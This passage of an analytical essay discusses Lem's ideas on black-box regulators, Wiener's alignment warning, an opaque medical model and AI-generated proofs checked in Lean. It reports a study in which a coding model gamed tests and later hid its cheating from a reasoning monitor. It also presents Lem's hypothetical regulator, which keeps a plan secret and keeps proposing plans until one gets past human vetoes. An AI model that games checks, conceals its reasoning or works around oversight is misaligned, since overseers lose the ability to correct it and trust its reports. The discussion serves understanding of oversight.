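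Lem's main example of such a regulator is a colony of ciliates, single-celled organisms that swim by beating tiny hairs. Someone adds powdered iron to their aquarium, and they swallow a little of it with their food. A magnet outside the glass then affects how they move. Changes in the magnetic field are the input, and the ciliates' behaviour is the output. "It has been done!" Lem writes, though he does not say by whom. He concedes that nobody knows what the device would be good for and that it is nothing like an intelligence amplifier. But its builders have made a working system out of parts they could not draw a diagram of.

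Beer had tried something very similar. He collected *Daphnia*, or water fleas, from a local pond and tried to get them to eat iron filings so he could connect them to other equipment by magnetic fields. He also tried *Euglena*, a single-celled organism, using light instead of magnets. Neither is a ciliate, so Lem may have misremembered Beer's experiments or read about somebody else's.

Beer also used young children. He got them to solve simultaneous equations by giving them positive and negative feedback, without teaching them the mathematics. This illustrates Lem's principle better than the ciliates do, because the output was an answer someone might want. Here too, Beer relied on brains he had not built and on equations whose solutions he could check.

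Finally he tried a whole pond in a tank, with hydras, water fleas, a leech and many microscopic organisms. In 1962 he reported that he sometimes tinkered with it in the middle of the night. He hoped that such a system would one day serve as the brain of a factory.

Pickering says that the work failed for a practical reason, not on a point of principle, because Beer could not find a useful way to connect a factory to any living system with enough variety. This mattered because a pond regulates itself, not a factory. If the price of steel falls and someone dims the light over the tank to represent this, the organisms will respond in whatever way suits them, and there is no reason why their response should suit the factory. Beer had plenty of variety but no equivalent of the relay in Ashby's homeostat, which moved the switches on whenever the needles strayed, so that the machine could come to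 rest only where Ashby wanted it to.

Lem's second example is a chemical system, made either from certain colloids (liquids such as milk, with fine particles suspended in them) or by passing an electric current through a mixture of solutions. The current makes some substance settle out, which changes how well the mixture conducts and so changes the current. His endnote cites a 1962 paper by Gordon Pask, another British cybernetician.

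Pask had got further than Beer. In the late 1950s he passed currents through solutions of metal salts, so that fine metal threads grew between the electrodes. The threads altered the path of the current, which altered where new threads grew. He supplied more current as a reward when the threads responded to sound, and this produced a structure that could tell two tones apart. He provided only the materials and the reward, without designing this "ear" beforehand. The reward served the same function as Ashby's relay, which may be why Pask succeeded where Beer failed. Telling two tones apart is much simpler than running a factory, and Lem acknowledges that such work had not led to a breakthrough and that many cyberneticians disliked it.

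Lem discusses Beer in the same chapter, but only in connection with a steel mill, and lists nothing by him in the bibliography.

### The brain, and the objection from evolution

On page 98 Lem asks how anyone can construct a black box and answers that people already are black boxes. A person gives orders to his body without knowing how it carries them out. The brain is the device closest to us, yet nobody knows exactly how it works, and trying to find out by introspection has badly misled psychologists.

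The brain is better evidence than the ciliates because it works and is as complex as anything Lem wants to build. It shows that a process with no plan and no understanding can produce such a system. It doesn't show that people could do the same in a reasonable time, an objection Lem himself raises on page 99. Nature took billions of years of trial and error, and a "cybernetic evolution" would probably take at least hundreds of thousands.

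Lem has no real answer to how such a system could be built. He says people will have to try every approach, especially those unavailable to evolution, and look for regulators in biochemistry, living cells and solid materials. He then cheerfully says that we are already halfway there, because we know what we want and that the task can be solved. But people knew for thousands of years that birds could fly, and this didn't bring them halfway to building an aeroplane.

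### A thousand wheels

Ashby gave a better answer in *Design for a Brain*. He imagines a system of a thousand variables, each with an even chance of reaching its correct state in any given second. They are like a thousand wheels, each half red and half black, that spin once a second and succeed by landing on red. How long it takes to get them all red depends on whether the wheels that are already red can stay red.

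| Rule | Average time until all 1,000 are red |
|---|---|
| All must show red on the same spin | about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| Spin one until it is red, leave it, go on to the next | about 33 minutes |
| Spin all together, and stop each one when it is red | about 11 seconds |

Under the first rule the chance of success on any spin is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Under the second, each wheel needs two spins on average, which makes 2,000 seconds. Under the third, about half the wheels stop after the first second, half of the rest after the next, and so on until none is left. (The book gives eight minutes and half a second for the last two cases. These do not agree with Ashby's own formulas, but his conclusion survives.)

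Crystals form in much the same way. A molecule can join whenever it happens to be moving in the right way, whatever the others are doing. If billions of molecules had to fall into place at the same moment, there would be no crystals.

This only works if the builder can recognise a partial success. A good combination lock with four dials gives no sign until all four are right, so a thief may need 10,000 attempts. If the lock clicks whenever a dial reaches the right number, he needs at most forty. An informative test can save even more. Ashby imagines someone looking for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he estimates has about 10⁷³ atoms. Checking a million atoms a second would take more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. But if the searcher could ask once a second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one, he would find it in just over four minutes.

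The builder must also be able to correct one part without upsetting the others. Ashby gives the example of a learner driver who can just keep the car in the middle of the road, but nearly mounts the pavement when he tries to change gear. In the homeostat every unit affected every other, so a version with a hundred units would have been close to the first row of the table. If people were like that, Ashby wrote, they would wait for ever to acquire the abilities of an adult. He concluded that the parts of a large system must be independent of each other for much of the time. Anyone who wants to build a black box by selection therefore has to hope that the task can be divided in this way.

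The wheel example does not fully answer the objection about evolution, because evolution keeps partial successes too. An eye that can only tell light from dark is useful to an animal, and its descendants can improve on it. This is why evolution needed billions of years rather than 10²⁹¹ centuries. People need another advantage to be faster than evolution.

Engineers have several advantages over evolution. Evolution takes a generation to produce each result, whereas the homeostat tried a new setting in moments. Engineers can also abandon a bad design, as Lem points out in a note to his last chapter, while evolution can only modify what already exists. And people can choose what to select for. Breeders produced the greyhound and the dachshund in a few thousand years without knowing about genes, although they started with an animal that could already survive, the wolf. Engineers who train neural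 networks can also calculate which way to change each weight instead of trying changes at random.

A system that adjusts itself by measuring how well it is working can miss harm that appears late, however fast it adjusts. In a note on pages 383 and 384, Lem describes a mechanical "tortoise" from a textbook by the Soviet engineer Ivakhnenko. It has no senses, only a device that measures how well it is working, and it wanders the room until it finds the place where heat, light and vibration disturb it least. Its designer does not have to foresee every disturbance. But Lem says the method fails if a problem is too complicated or if the damage is delayed, as it is with radioactivity. The tortoise would settle in a radioactive corner. Similarly, a hospital that chose its treatments by how many patients recovered within a month could keep using one that caused cancer twenty years later.

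### Turing and von Neumann

The English mathematician Alan Turing noticed before Lem that the maker of a machine might not understand it. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it with rewards and punishments. He said that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

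That last advantage depends on some understanding. An experimenter who knows why the machine gave a wrong answer can go straight to the fault instead of trying changes blindly. Lem's principle describes when builders can do without such knowledge, but the work may take them longer without it.

The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to explaining why people might be unable to write a plan. In a 1948 lecture at the Hixon Symposium, he discussed how people see that two shapes are alike. They recognise a triangle even if its sides are curved or only its corners are marked, and nobody could list all the shapes that count. He suggested that the simplest complete description of this ability might be the wiring of the visual part of the brain. Any description in words or logic might be longer and harder to handle than the wiring itself.

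This is consistent with Lem's example of the sperm, where a very small formula is enough to produce a very large device, because the formula is a recipe for making the device, not an account of how it works. The recipe for the homeostat was short, but a full account of what it would do with every setting and every disturbance would be very long. A builder needs only the recipe, which resolves the puzzle about lifting oneself by one's hair and explains how he can end up with a machine he cannot describe.

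Lem's bibliography lists Turing's paper but nothing by von Neumann. Lem goes further than Turing in two respects. For Turing, the teacher's ignorance is a side effect of teaching, whereas Lem recommends ignorance as a method and wants to apply it to factories, transport and medicine. Lem is also willing to build with parts that nobody understands, while Turing's machine is a digital computer, in which people understand every component and the teacher loses track only of the whole. Parts like Lem's make it much harder to find out later how the device works. An investigator can stop a computer and read everything in its memory, even without making sense of it, but would not know where to start with a tank of ciliates.

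## Regulators that cannot report what they are doing

A builder who picks a machine by its results has to decide which results he wants, and he may not think of everything. On pages 99 to 110, Lem imagines black boxes running a steel mill and then a national economy. He concludes that they could do serious harm that nobody could report, because nobody would know about it.

### The steel mill

Stafford Beer, who had hoped to use a pond to control a factory, also designed a theoretical steel mill that could run itself. Its "brain" would be a homeostat that reorganised production whenever ore ran short or demand fell, until balance returned. Beer modelled the mill on a living organism, and some experts objected that it lacked "religion". Lem takes the objection seriously. An organism's only standard of value is its own survival, and biologists do not call a hungry predator evil. He asks whether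 the mill would have the right to devour its competitors, and whether it should turn itself into a plastics factory if nobody needed steel.

Beer answered that a board of owners would make the general decisions and the box would only carry them out. Lem thinks this only appears to remove the moral questions from the box. If the board orders a five per cent cut in costs, the box could buy cheaper coal, lower wages or dismiss the night shift, and the board would not have chosen which.

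The directors could insist on approving every decision that affects people, but then the mill would no longer regulate itself. They also could not expect the box to report the social consequences of each step. If the box acts without their approval, it will affect people's lives in ways its makers did not foresee. In Lem's worst case, the box runs the mill so well that it bankrupts all competitors and brings down the country's economy.

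Lem does not discuss intermediate arrangements. The board could require the box to get approval before dismissing more than fifty people in a month, which would leave it most of its independence. But a box that adjusts itself by results might soon settle on dismissing forty-nine a month, because the board blocks larger dismissals. Lem makes a similar point about labour law. If programmers write it into the box, the box will treat workers better but may treat rival companies or foreign steelmakers worse.

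### A regulator for the whole economy

The obvious remedy is another black box to supervise the ones in the factories. From page 103 on, Lem imagines a regulator that enforces labour law and fair competition and tries to end unemployment. It would have to learn from its mistakes, so it might begin by leading the country through a series of terrible crises. It might also report that its instructions conflict, since automating the factories puts people out of work unless the state also acts, for example by paying to retrain them.

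Lem then supposes that the regulator has finally balanced the economy. Its forecasts show that the population is growing too fast and the standard of living will start to fall next year or in thirty years. It also receives information about a chemical that is harmless to health but reduces the number of days a year on which women can conceive from more than a hundred to several. It decides to add tiny doses of the chemical to drinking water throughout the country.

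The plan works only if it stays secret, because people who knew about it would drink from rivers and wells instead. Secrecy is part of the most effective plan, even though nobody programmed the regulator to be secretive. Lem calls this kind of government "cryptocracy", and he imagines the designers adding two safeguards against it. The program requires the regulator to publish every change it intends to make, and a group of human advisers can stop any plan with a "safety brake". The advisers stop this plan because its flaw is obvious.

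Lem expects the advisers to find most other cases much harder. If they used machines to check the plans, they would have to know whether to trust those machines too. If they block the regulator's plans too often, it no longer regulates anything and society falls into chaos. It is also unclear whose interests the advisers would represent. Lem's example is the United States, where he thinks such a body would have blocked free health care, as Congress blocked President Kennedy's proposals. Congress did pass Medicare, public health insurance for the elderly, in 1965, so a veto may only delay a plan that someone keeps proposing.

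The regulator, too, would keep proposing plans. After two or three vetoes it might encourage people to marry late or make small families financially attractive, and if that failed it would try something less direct. Suppose that half of the plans that would lower the birth rate do obvious harm, 40 per cent do none, and 10 per cent do harm that the advisers cannot recognise. Without a brake, the regulator's first plan is harmful in six cases out of ten. With a brake, the regulator keeps proposing plans until one passes, and that plan is harmful in one case out of five. The brake makes harm much less likely overall, but it doubles the chance of hidden harm, from one in ten to one in five.

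### The two medicines

Lem's next example is a medicine with a hidden harm. It prevents tooth decay but also mutates a gene. The mutated gene lowers fertility only when it meets another mutated gene, one produced by a medicine that men take to prevent baldness.

The regulator has no information about genes. It searches for correlations among millions of social phenomena and detects that population growth falls as use of the tooth medicine rises. It reports this to the advisers, who test the medicine on animals. The tests show no drop in fertility, because the animals are not also taking a baldness medicine, so the advisers have no reason to use the brake. The regulator promotes the tooth medicine in every way it can, and both genes spread until they occur together often enough to reduce the number of births.

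Such an effect would be small at first. If one person in a hundred carries each gene, and the two are independent, only one person in 10,000 carries both. If one in three carries each, one in nine carries both. Lem makes the genes recessive, which would delay the effect further. One in 10,000 is still 5,000 people in a country of fifty million, and a machine that reads all the national statistics might detect them. The advisers could not easily find the cause by testing combinations of medicines, because 10,000 medicines on the market would make almost fifty million pairs.

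Lem admits that the example is crude but says the thalidomide affair shows that it is not improbable. Doctors prescribed thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, until it turned out to cause severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The affair is good evidence that a harmful medicine can reach the public, but thalidomide did its damage alone and within months, so doctors discovered the cause after a few years. People might take much longer to discover the regulator's mistakes. Lem imagines them finding out after a century that their prosperity has come with a short tail on every sixth child, or with a general fall in intelligence, because clever people are harder to regulate.

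### Why disclosure fails without deceit

The argument against the regulator has five premises:

1. The regulator always acts on partial knowledge.
2. It uses correlations without knowing their causes.
3. No list of rules can cover every harm in advance.
4. Human advisers can veto only the harm they recognise.
5. A regulator that does not know what it is doing cannot disclose it.

None of the premises involves deceit, and Lem says that the box is no "electronic Satan". In the drinking water case, the regulator has a plan that it could disclose and a reason to keep it secret. In the medicines case, it hides nothing and even reports the correlation, but the public still does not learn what is happening because nobody knows. A stricter duty to publish would therefore help only in the drinking water case.

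The second premise needs care, because someone can know that one thing causes another without knowing how. The regulator could have supplied the tooth medicine to randomly chosen towns and compared their birth rates with those of the other towns. This would have shown whether the medicine lowered the number of births, but it would not have revealed the genes.

Much of this is also true of a ministry of health. Lem concedes that human managers often do not know the far-reaching consequences of their decisions. The machine makes matters worse by searching so widely. Officials who wanted fewer births would probably never think of toothpaste or tooth medicine, whereas the regulator tries every statistic it has. It is therefore more likely to find a measure that works by doing hidden damage, and it lacks the medical knowledge that might flag the danger.

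Lem thinks a machine could regulate a society but considers it undesirable, and some of his reasons have nothing to do with how much the machine knows. A regulator can choose only among the states that a system allows. If private ownership must be preserved, the regulator may be able to keep a capitalist economy stable only by force, which Lem compares to holding up a collapsing building with iron clamps. Beer's mill owners would hardly accept a brain that decided to halve their profits. The parts of a machine need only the information their work requires, but people want to know about their society as a whole. Society may also change its goals after it has built the regulator.

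Lem would let black boxes handle individual economic and administrative tasks, and would let scientists use them as an "experimental training ground" for studying how societies behave. But he writes on page 110 that the decision and the plan of action should "always remain in human hands". In a note to his seventh chapter, he repeats that it would be physically possible to hand such choices over to a machine, but that this seems unacceptable.

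But running a steel mill is also an individual task, and Lem has just argued that a black box in charge of one could ruin a country. The size of the task may matter less than whether people would notice the damage in time and could undo it.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Lem says that Norbert Wiener had such consequences in mind when he devoted a chapter of the new edition of *Cybernetics* to the unpredictable results of regulators. Wiener had already published a warning in *Science*, titled *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). One of his examples was a machine that learns to play checkers by changing the weight it gives to different features of a position, according to which weights would have fitted the games it won. After ten to twenty hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

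Wiener argued that designers lose an effective understanding of many of the steps by which such a machine reaches its conclusions. They may discover a problem too late, like a driver who cannot stop before hitting a wall. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

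Wiener compared these machines to the magic in stories, which grants every wish literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) credits him with describing what writers on AI ethics now call the value alignment problem, the problem of matching a machine's goals to human values, which people can hardly put into words.

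Speed is central to Wiener's warning but not to Lem's second example. The owner of the bottle factory finds out what has gone wrong, but too late. In the story of the two medicines, people have years to stop the campaign for the tooth medicine but do not know they have a reason to.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the company's checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules he has specified. *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (Burck, 1964), published in *Fortune* in the same year as Lem's book, makes a similar claim that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and program.

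Samuel was right that the bottle factory involves no magic, but this hardly answers Wiener, because the factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. Samuel gave his program the rules of checkers and a method of learning, but he did not choose the final weights.

Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, was harsher, writing that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but few of them learned from experience, so the machines that worried Wiener most had had little opportunity to do harm.

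### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in the United States to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers came close to letting a neural network influence these decisions.

The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. On one set of records, the neural networks scored 0.86, and logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about a patient, scored 0.77. Another set had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died. On that set, the networks led by only about 0.02.

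The team had also trained a less accurate program that expressed what it learned as readable rules. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

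Suppose that 20 in every 100 asthmatic patients would die at home but only 5 would die in intensive care. The hospital's records show only the lower death rate. A program that sends asthmatic patients home because of that rate takes away the intensive care that kept it low.

The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based program had learned the asthma pattern, the neural networks certainly had too. They had not seen it in the networks, although they could have tested for it by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without. They also knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the data. They rejected the networks because they did not know what else might need repairing. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the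 asthma pattern, but they could correct it there by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read. They used 9,847 of the patients to train it and the other 4,352 to test it. Its formula is a sum:

log odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and b is the same for everyone. Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect. The model has 46 graphs for single facts about a patient and ten for pairs of facts. If a patient's risk is 10 per cent, a graph that adds 1 to the log odds raises it to about 23 per cent. The graph for asthma still lowered the predicted risk, but anyone who knew it was misleading could delete or redraw it without changing the others. The model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It also associated chronic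 lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma, and the original project had missed both associations.

The case supports Lem's first four premises. The 46 facts did not include how intensively doctors had treated each patient, so the models had only partial information. They used a correlation without its cause, and no one had thought to write a rule about asthma beforehand. The doctors recognised the danger because they happened to see the rule in a readable program and already knew that asthma was dangerous. They might well have accepted an equally misleading rule about an obscure blood test.

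However, the models only made predictions, whereas Lem's regulator acts on what it finds. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model suits health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The pattern the model has learned becomes dangerous when someone uses it to change that care, and a regulator's job is to make changes.

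### Machines that can state their plans

The pneumonia networks produced a number without an explanation. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a similar case, a network that answered questions about pictures, such as whether a window had drapes. The network examined the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed, rather than looking for a window, apparently because the windows with drapes in its training pictures were often in bedrooms. The researchers discovered this only by tracking which parts of the picture it examined.

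Many language models of 2025 and 2026, which are neural networks that produce text, can state their plans in words. They often write out their reasoning before they act, and people can question them about it at every step, which Lem thought impossible with a black box. (Whether their answers are accurate is another matter.)

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe training a language model to write programs by rewarding it when its programs passed certain tests. The model found ways to pass tests without solving the problem, and often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to do so. Another model that read this reasoning was much better at catching the cheating than one that saw only the actions and final answers.

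Lem's fifth premise does not apply to this model, because it had a plan and stated it. But the researchers then penalised the model for reasoning about cheating as well. With enough of this training, it left the plan out of its reasoning and still cheated on many tasks. Lem's regulator responds to vetoes in much the same way, by moving on to plans that the advisers do not recognise. Unlike Lem's regulator, the model had been able to disclose what it was doing before training taught it not to.

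The ability to use language would have helped less with the two medicines. Lem's regulator had already reported the correlation to its advisers, and a language model could have done the same. The model might have added something useful, since medical texts discuss how drugs interact, and it could have suggested comparing families who used other medicines too. But if nobody had studied the two genes, it could only have guessed among almost fifty million pairs, and the advisers could not have got the answer by asking it more questions.

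## Machine results too complex for people to check

In the story of the two medicines, the regulator could not report the harm it did because nobody knew about it. In "Doubts and Antinomies", at the end of his fourth chapter, Lem considers machines whose results people cannot follow even though they are printed in full.

### The gnostic machine

Shortly after his remarks about algorithms on page 143, Lem asks whether machines could think beyond the limits of human understanding. He rejects a comforting comparison between such machines and a mathematics teacher, in which children understand Euclid's geometry although they would never have invented it and, by analogy, adults could understand whatever a machine discovered. Lem objects that the teacher did not invent geometry either. Euclid was human, so it is no surprise that other humans can learn what he knew.

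Lem imagines a gnostic machine, which would produce scientific theories by itself. Ashby's intelligence amplifier could not do this, he argues, because it only selects among options, and a scientist sometimes has to guess that an option exists at all. The gnostic machine would be most useful for systems with very many variables. Physicists can study atoms without thinking about bridges, but sociologists cannot separate the levels of a society so neatly, because sometimes an individual determines what happens and sometimes the crowd does. A theory of society might therefore be an enormous system of equations, and Lem asks whether people could use it.

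Lem compares the equations with the genetic text of a cell. An egg cell may contain as much information as an encyclopedia, but its future readers will know its language because they will know chemistry and embryology. Readers of the machine's theory would first have to learn its language and rules. They might also read too slowly. A bacterium divides hundreds of times while someone reads through its genetic text. The terms of the equations might also be too large to hold in the mind. If there were 100,000 equations and each took ten minutes to read, a reader would need about ten years of full-time work to finish. By then the reader would have forgotten how the theory began, and the society would have changed.

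Someone who cannot follow the machine's theory could ask the machine for a shorter version. Lem answers with a fairy tale about a king eager for knowledge. A sage brings him a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, and finally a few large books that one slave can carry, but even these are too much for the king. Lem expects that every reduction of the machine's theory would likewise lose something and still leave it too complicated.

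This is too gloomy as a general rule, and Lem's next chapter has a counterexample. Mr Smith, a bank clerk, lives with his puritanical aunt and her female lodger in a glass-fronted house. A scientist across the street could try to predict their movements from the paths of 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, but would need about fifteen billion years just to record where the molecules started. The scientist need only notice that Mr Smith kisses the lodger when the aunt goes down to the cellar for vegetables. This theory leaves out almost everything but still answers the question. Short theories may also answer some questions about societies. Lem's point about individuals and crowds is a reason to doubt this, but it doesn't rule it out.

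### Growing a theory

In his seventh chapter, Lem proposes "information farming", a way of getting theories without writing equations. He starts from the fact that nature solves problems without mathematics. Writing out the chemistry of an embryo's development would take quadrillions of formulas, more than would fit on all the land and oceans of the Earth, but fertilising an egg produces the organism without any of them.

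The farm would work by selection, like Ashby's homeostat. It would start with several trillion large molecules, each changing over time in its own way. If the farmers want to predict the weather, a device Lem calls a "sieve" measures it and makes specks whose structure records the measurements. Molecules in the matching state stick to the specks and move to the next container, where the sieve tests them against the next day's weather. The others drop out. The molecules that pass every test are a working model of the weather. A second generation then models the first with fewer variables. Molecules that leave out something important soon become inaccurate, so the survivors have kept what matters, and Lem calls them a theory.

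A molecule could also pass by luck. If each test had two possible outcomes and the molecules guessed, about one in a trillion would pass forty tests in a row, and Lem starts with several trillion. The farmers would need many more tests, or some idea why the survivors were right. Lem says people could translate a finished theory into their own language, but the story of the king gives little reason to expect a translation short enough to read. He admits that he does not know how to make the molecules, and compares himself to Liao Shi Ming, who taught dragon-fighting to a student who could not find a dragon.

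On pages 360 and 361 of the book, Lem praises the language of chromosomes, which has an alphabet of twenty amino acids and produces bacteria, termites and hummingbirds without containing a theory of any of them. He wants people to learn it because it creates philosophers, while human languages create only philosophies. He also imagines artificial seeds that would grow into anything one can make from silica when planted in the sand of another planet. A "sentence" in this language is true if the organism survives. But as Lem says, a false one may take a generation or more to fail, so anyone who wrote a new sentence might wait a long time to learn whether it was safe.

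### The controller and the coin

Lem worries more about machines that coordinate production, trade and research than about theories nobody can read, which do little harm if they go unused. The machines do this locally at first and eventually for the whole planet. Their plans will sometimes conflict, and the people who have to settle these conflicts will need machines of their own to follow the calculations.

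A coordinating machine is worth building only if it can handle more variables than a person can. But then its human controller cannot judge its decisions without a second machine, which is in effect a double of the first. If the two machines agree, he merely carries the tape from one to the other, and if they disagree, he can only choose between them by tossing a coin.

The machines may disagree even if neither is faulty. Each has to weigh conflicting interests, such as cheap food for city dwellers and a decent income for farmers, and nobody can assign values to those interests in advance that would settle every conflict. Lem compares the machines to people who play the same chess opponent one after another, since nobody expects their games to be identical.

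A government could forbid coordinating machines whose results people cannot assess. Lem drafts a decree to this effect and calls it "pure fiction". As a civilisation becomes more complex, he argues, it needs closer regulation, just as a human body needs more than an amoeba does, and sooner or later the economy will require machines that the decree forbids. A medieval city needed only water and food, whereas a modern one becomes a nightmare without electricity, as Manhattan did when the lifts and underground trains stopped. (This is presumably the power cut of 1965, in which case Lem added the passage after the first edition.)

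The argument shows that a ban would be expensive, but governments sometimes ban useful things, such as asbestos. A country might accept slower growth to keep an economy that its officials can understand. It would find this harder if its rivals did not do the same.

Lem ends with a weaker machine that only gives advice. On page 110 he wanted decisions to stay in human hands, and here he allows that they may stay there for ever. But whenever people reject the machine's advice, they do worse than if they had taken it. After several painful lessons, humanity could turn into a well-behaved child. People would then be obeying "No One" for their own good, although nobody had seized power. Lem is alluding to the cave of Polyphemus, the Cyclops whom Odysseus told that his name was No One.

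These lessons would be harder to learn than Lem suggests. If a government rejects a plan and unemployment rises, it still does not know what would have happened under the plan. The machine could supply a forecast, but nobody could check that either. A long record of good advice would be better evidence. People trust weather forecasts for this reason, without understanding how meteorologists make them, but they can compare those forecasts with the weather every day.

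### Proofs that nobody has followed

Checking a result sometimes takes a less complex machine than the one that produced it, contrary to the assumption behind Lem's dilemma. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a minute or two. Similarly, mathematicians can check proofs with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small part of Lean, the kernel, does the final checking. People can understand the kernel completely, and the check works the same way no matter who or what found the proof.

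Someone still has to read the statement of the theorem to be sure that Lean has checked the right one, but this is much less work than reading the proof.

In October and November 2026, OpenAI settled the old question of how quickly the work of multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers, must grow with their size. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows each. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can approach. Many researchers expected it to be 2, because the answer has n² entries, but the best methods known by the summer of 2026 had reached about 2.371. OpenAI's October paper showed that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and its November paper showed that no lower exponent is possible.

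Other researchers soon understood the October proof. By the end of that month, Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had generalised its central construction and written out an explicit method. His first step is easy to follow. Suppose someone wants to multiply a polynomial A by three others, P₁, P₂ and P₃. He computes only two products:

A(P₁ − zP₂) and A(P₂ − zP₃)

He then multiplies the right-hand product by z and adds it to the left-hand product. The terms with P₂ cancel, leaving AP₁ − z²AP₃. If AP₁ has no power of z above the first, he can read it off from the sum and find AP₂ and AP₃ by subtraction.

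The polynomials in brackets are slightly longer than the originals, and this cancels the saving. But with more polynomials the sum has a gap in the middle, where part of a further product fits. In this way c multiplications yield c + 2 results. By repeating the trick, Pass can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is 2.367, already slightly better than the summer's record. As c grows, the logarithms approach 3/c and 2/c, and the whole expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2, which is 9/4. (Pass warns that the method has enormous hidden costs, so it will not speed up any real computer.)

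*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof in another way and extends it beyond the complex numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) extends it similarly and identifies a barrier to pushing the method further. In this case, the proof did become shorter without losing the theorem. The Lean version of Pass's proof has about 3,600 lines, compared with about 20,700 for OpenAI's, though OpenAI's also includes general-purpose material.

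Pass used an OpenAI model to study OpenAI's proof, and another AI system wrote his Lean code, which he did not verify himself. Lem's controller also turned to a second machine but got nothing he could judge, while Pass ended up with an argument that other mathematicians can follow on paper.

The November proof is much harder to follow. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Maier (2026) outlines its 111 pages. According to the proof, a faster method could be used to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would become smaller than another theorem allows, so no faster method exists. Lean has checked that the exponent is 9/4, but Maier leaves most of the argument in between for specialists to judge. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) assumes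 that proofs of this kind from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct and thinks people may need years to understand them.

Even a specialist may know that a proof is right before understanding why. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an earlier OpenAI proof that starts where the writer's own paper left off. The writer presumes that the proof is correct because it has a Lean version, but calls the accompanying account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque" because it introduces the key idea without showing how anyone would think of it. The opacity may be temporary, since the writer expected to need time to digest the proof.

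A checker also does not show which parts of a proof are interesting. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November paper contained another important result, on how large a circuit must be to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at OpenAI noticed it until two outside mathematicians read the proof. Someone who had read only the certified statement would have missed it.

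In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which was that any smooth four-dimensional space that can be continuously deformed into a sphere also matches the sphere smoothly, without creases. OpenAI published six papers, which total about 465 pages according to 杨's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026). It also published a Lean proof that an exception exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many exceptions.

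OpenAI reached the result by two routes, only one of which has a Lean proof. The other uses a theory that Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted to see the theory used and joked that, without a Lean proof, the argument might be "nonsense". Morrison then started a project to write one and invited readers to let their AIs help. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers, none formalised in Lean, after someone found a sign error.

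Lem was right about how long people would need to read machine results. In early October, the headline in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* was about 377 OpenAI proofs. A mathematician who read one a week would need more than seven years, and OpenAI published the November paper after seven weeks. Lean lets people use such results before they have read the proofs, but they still have to check that each formal statement means what they think it does. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) treats checking the statements as a separate task from running the checker.

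### Economic plans have no proof checker

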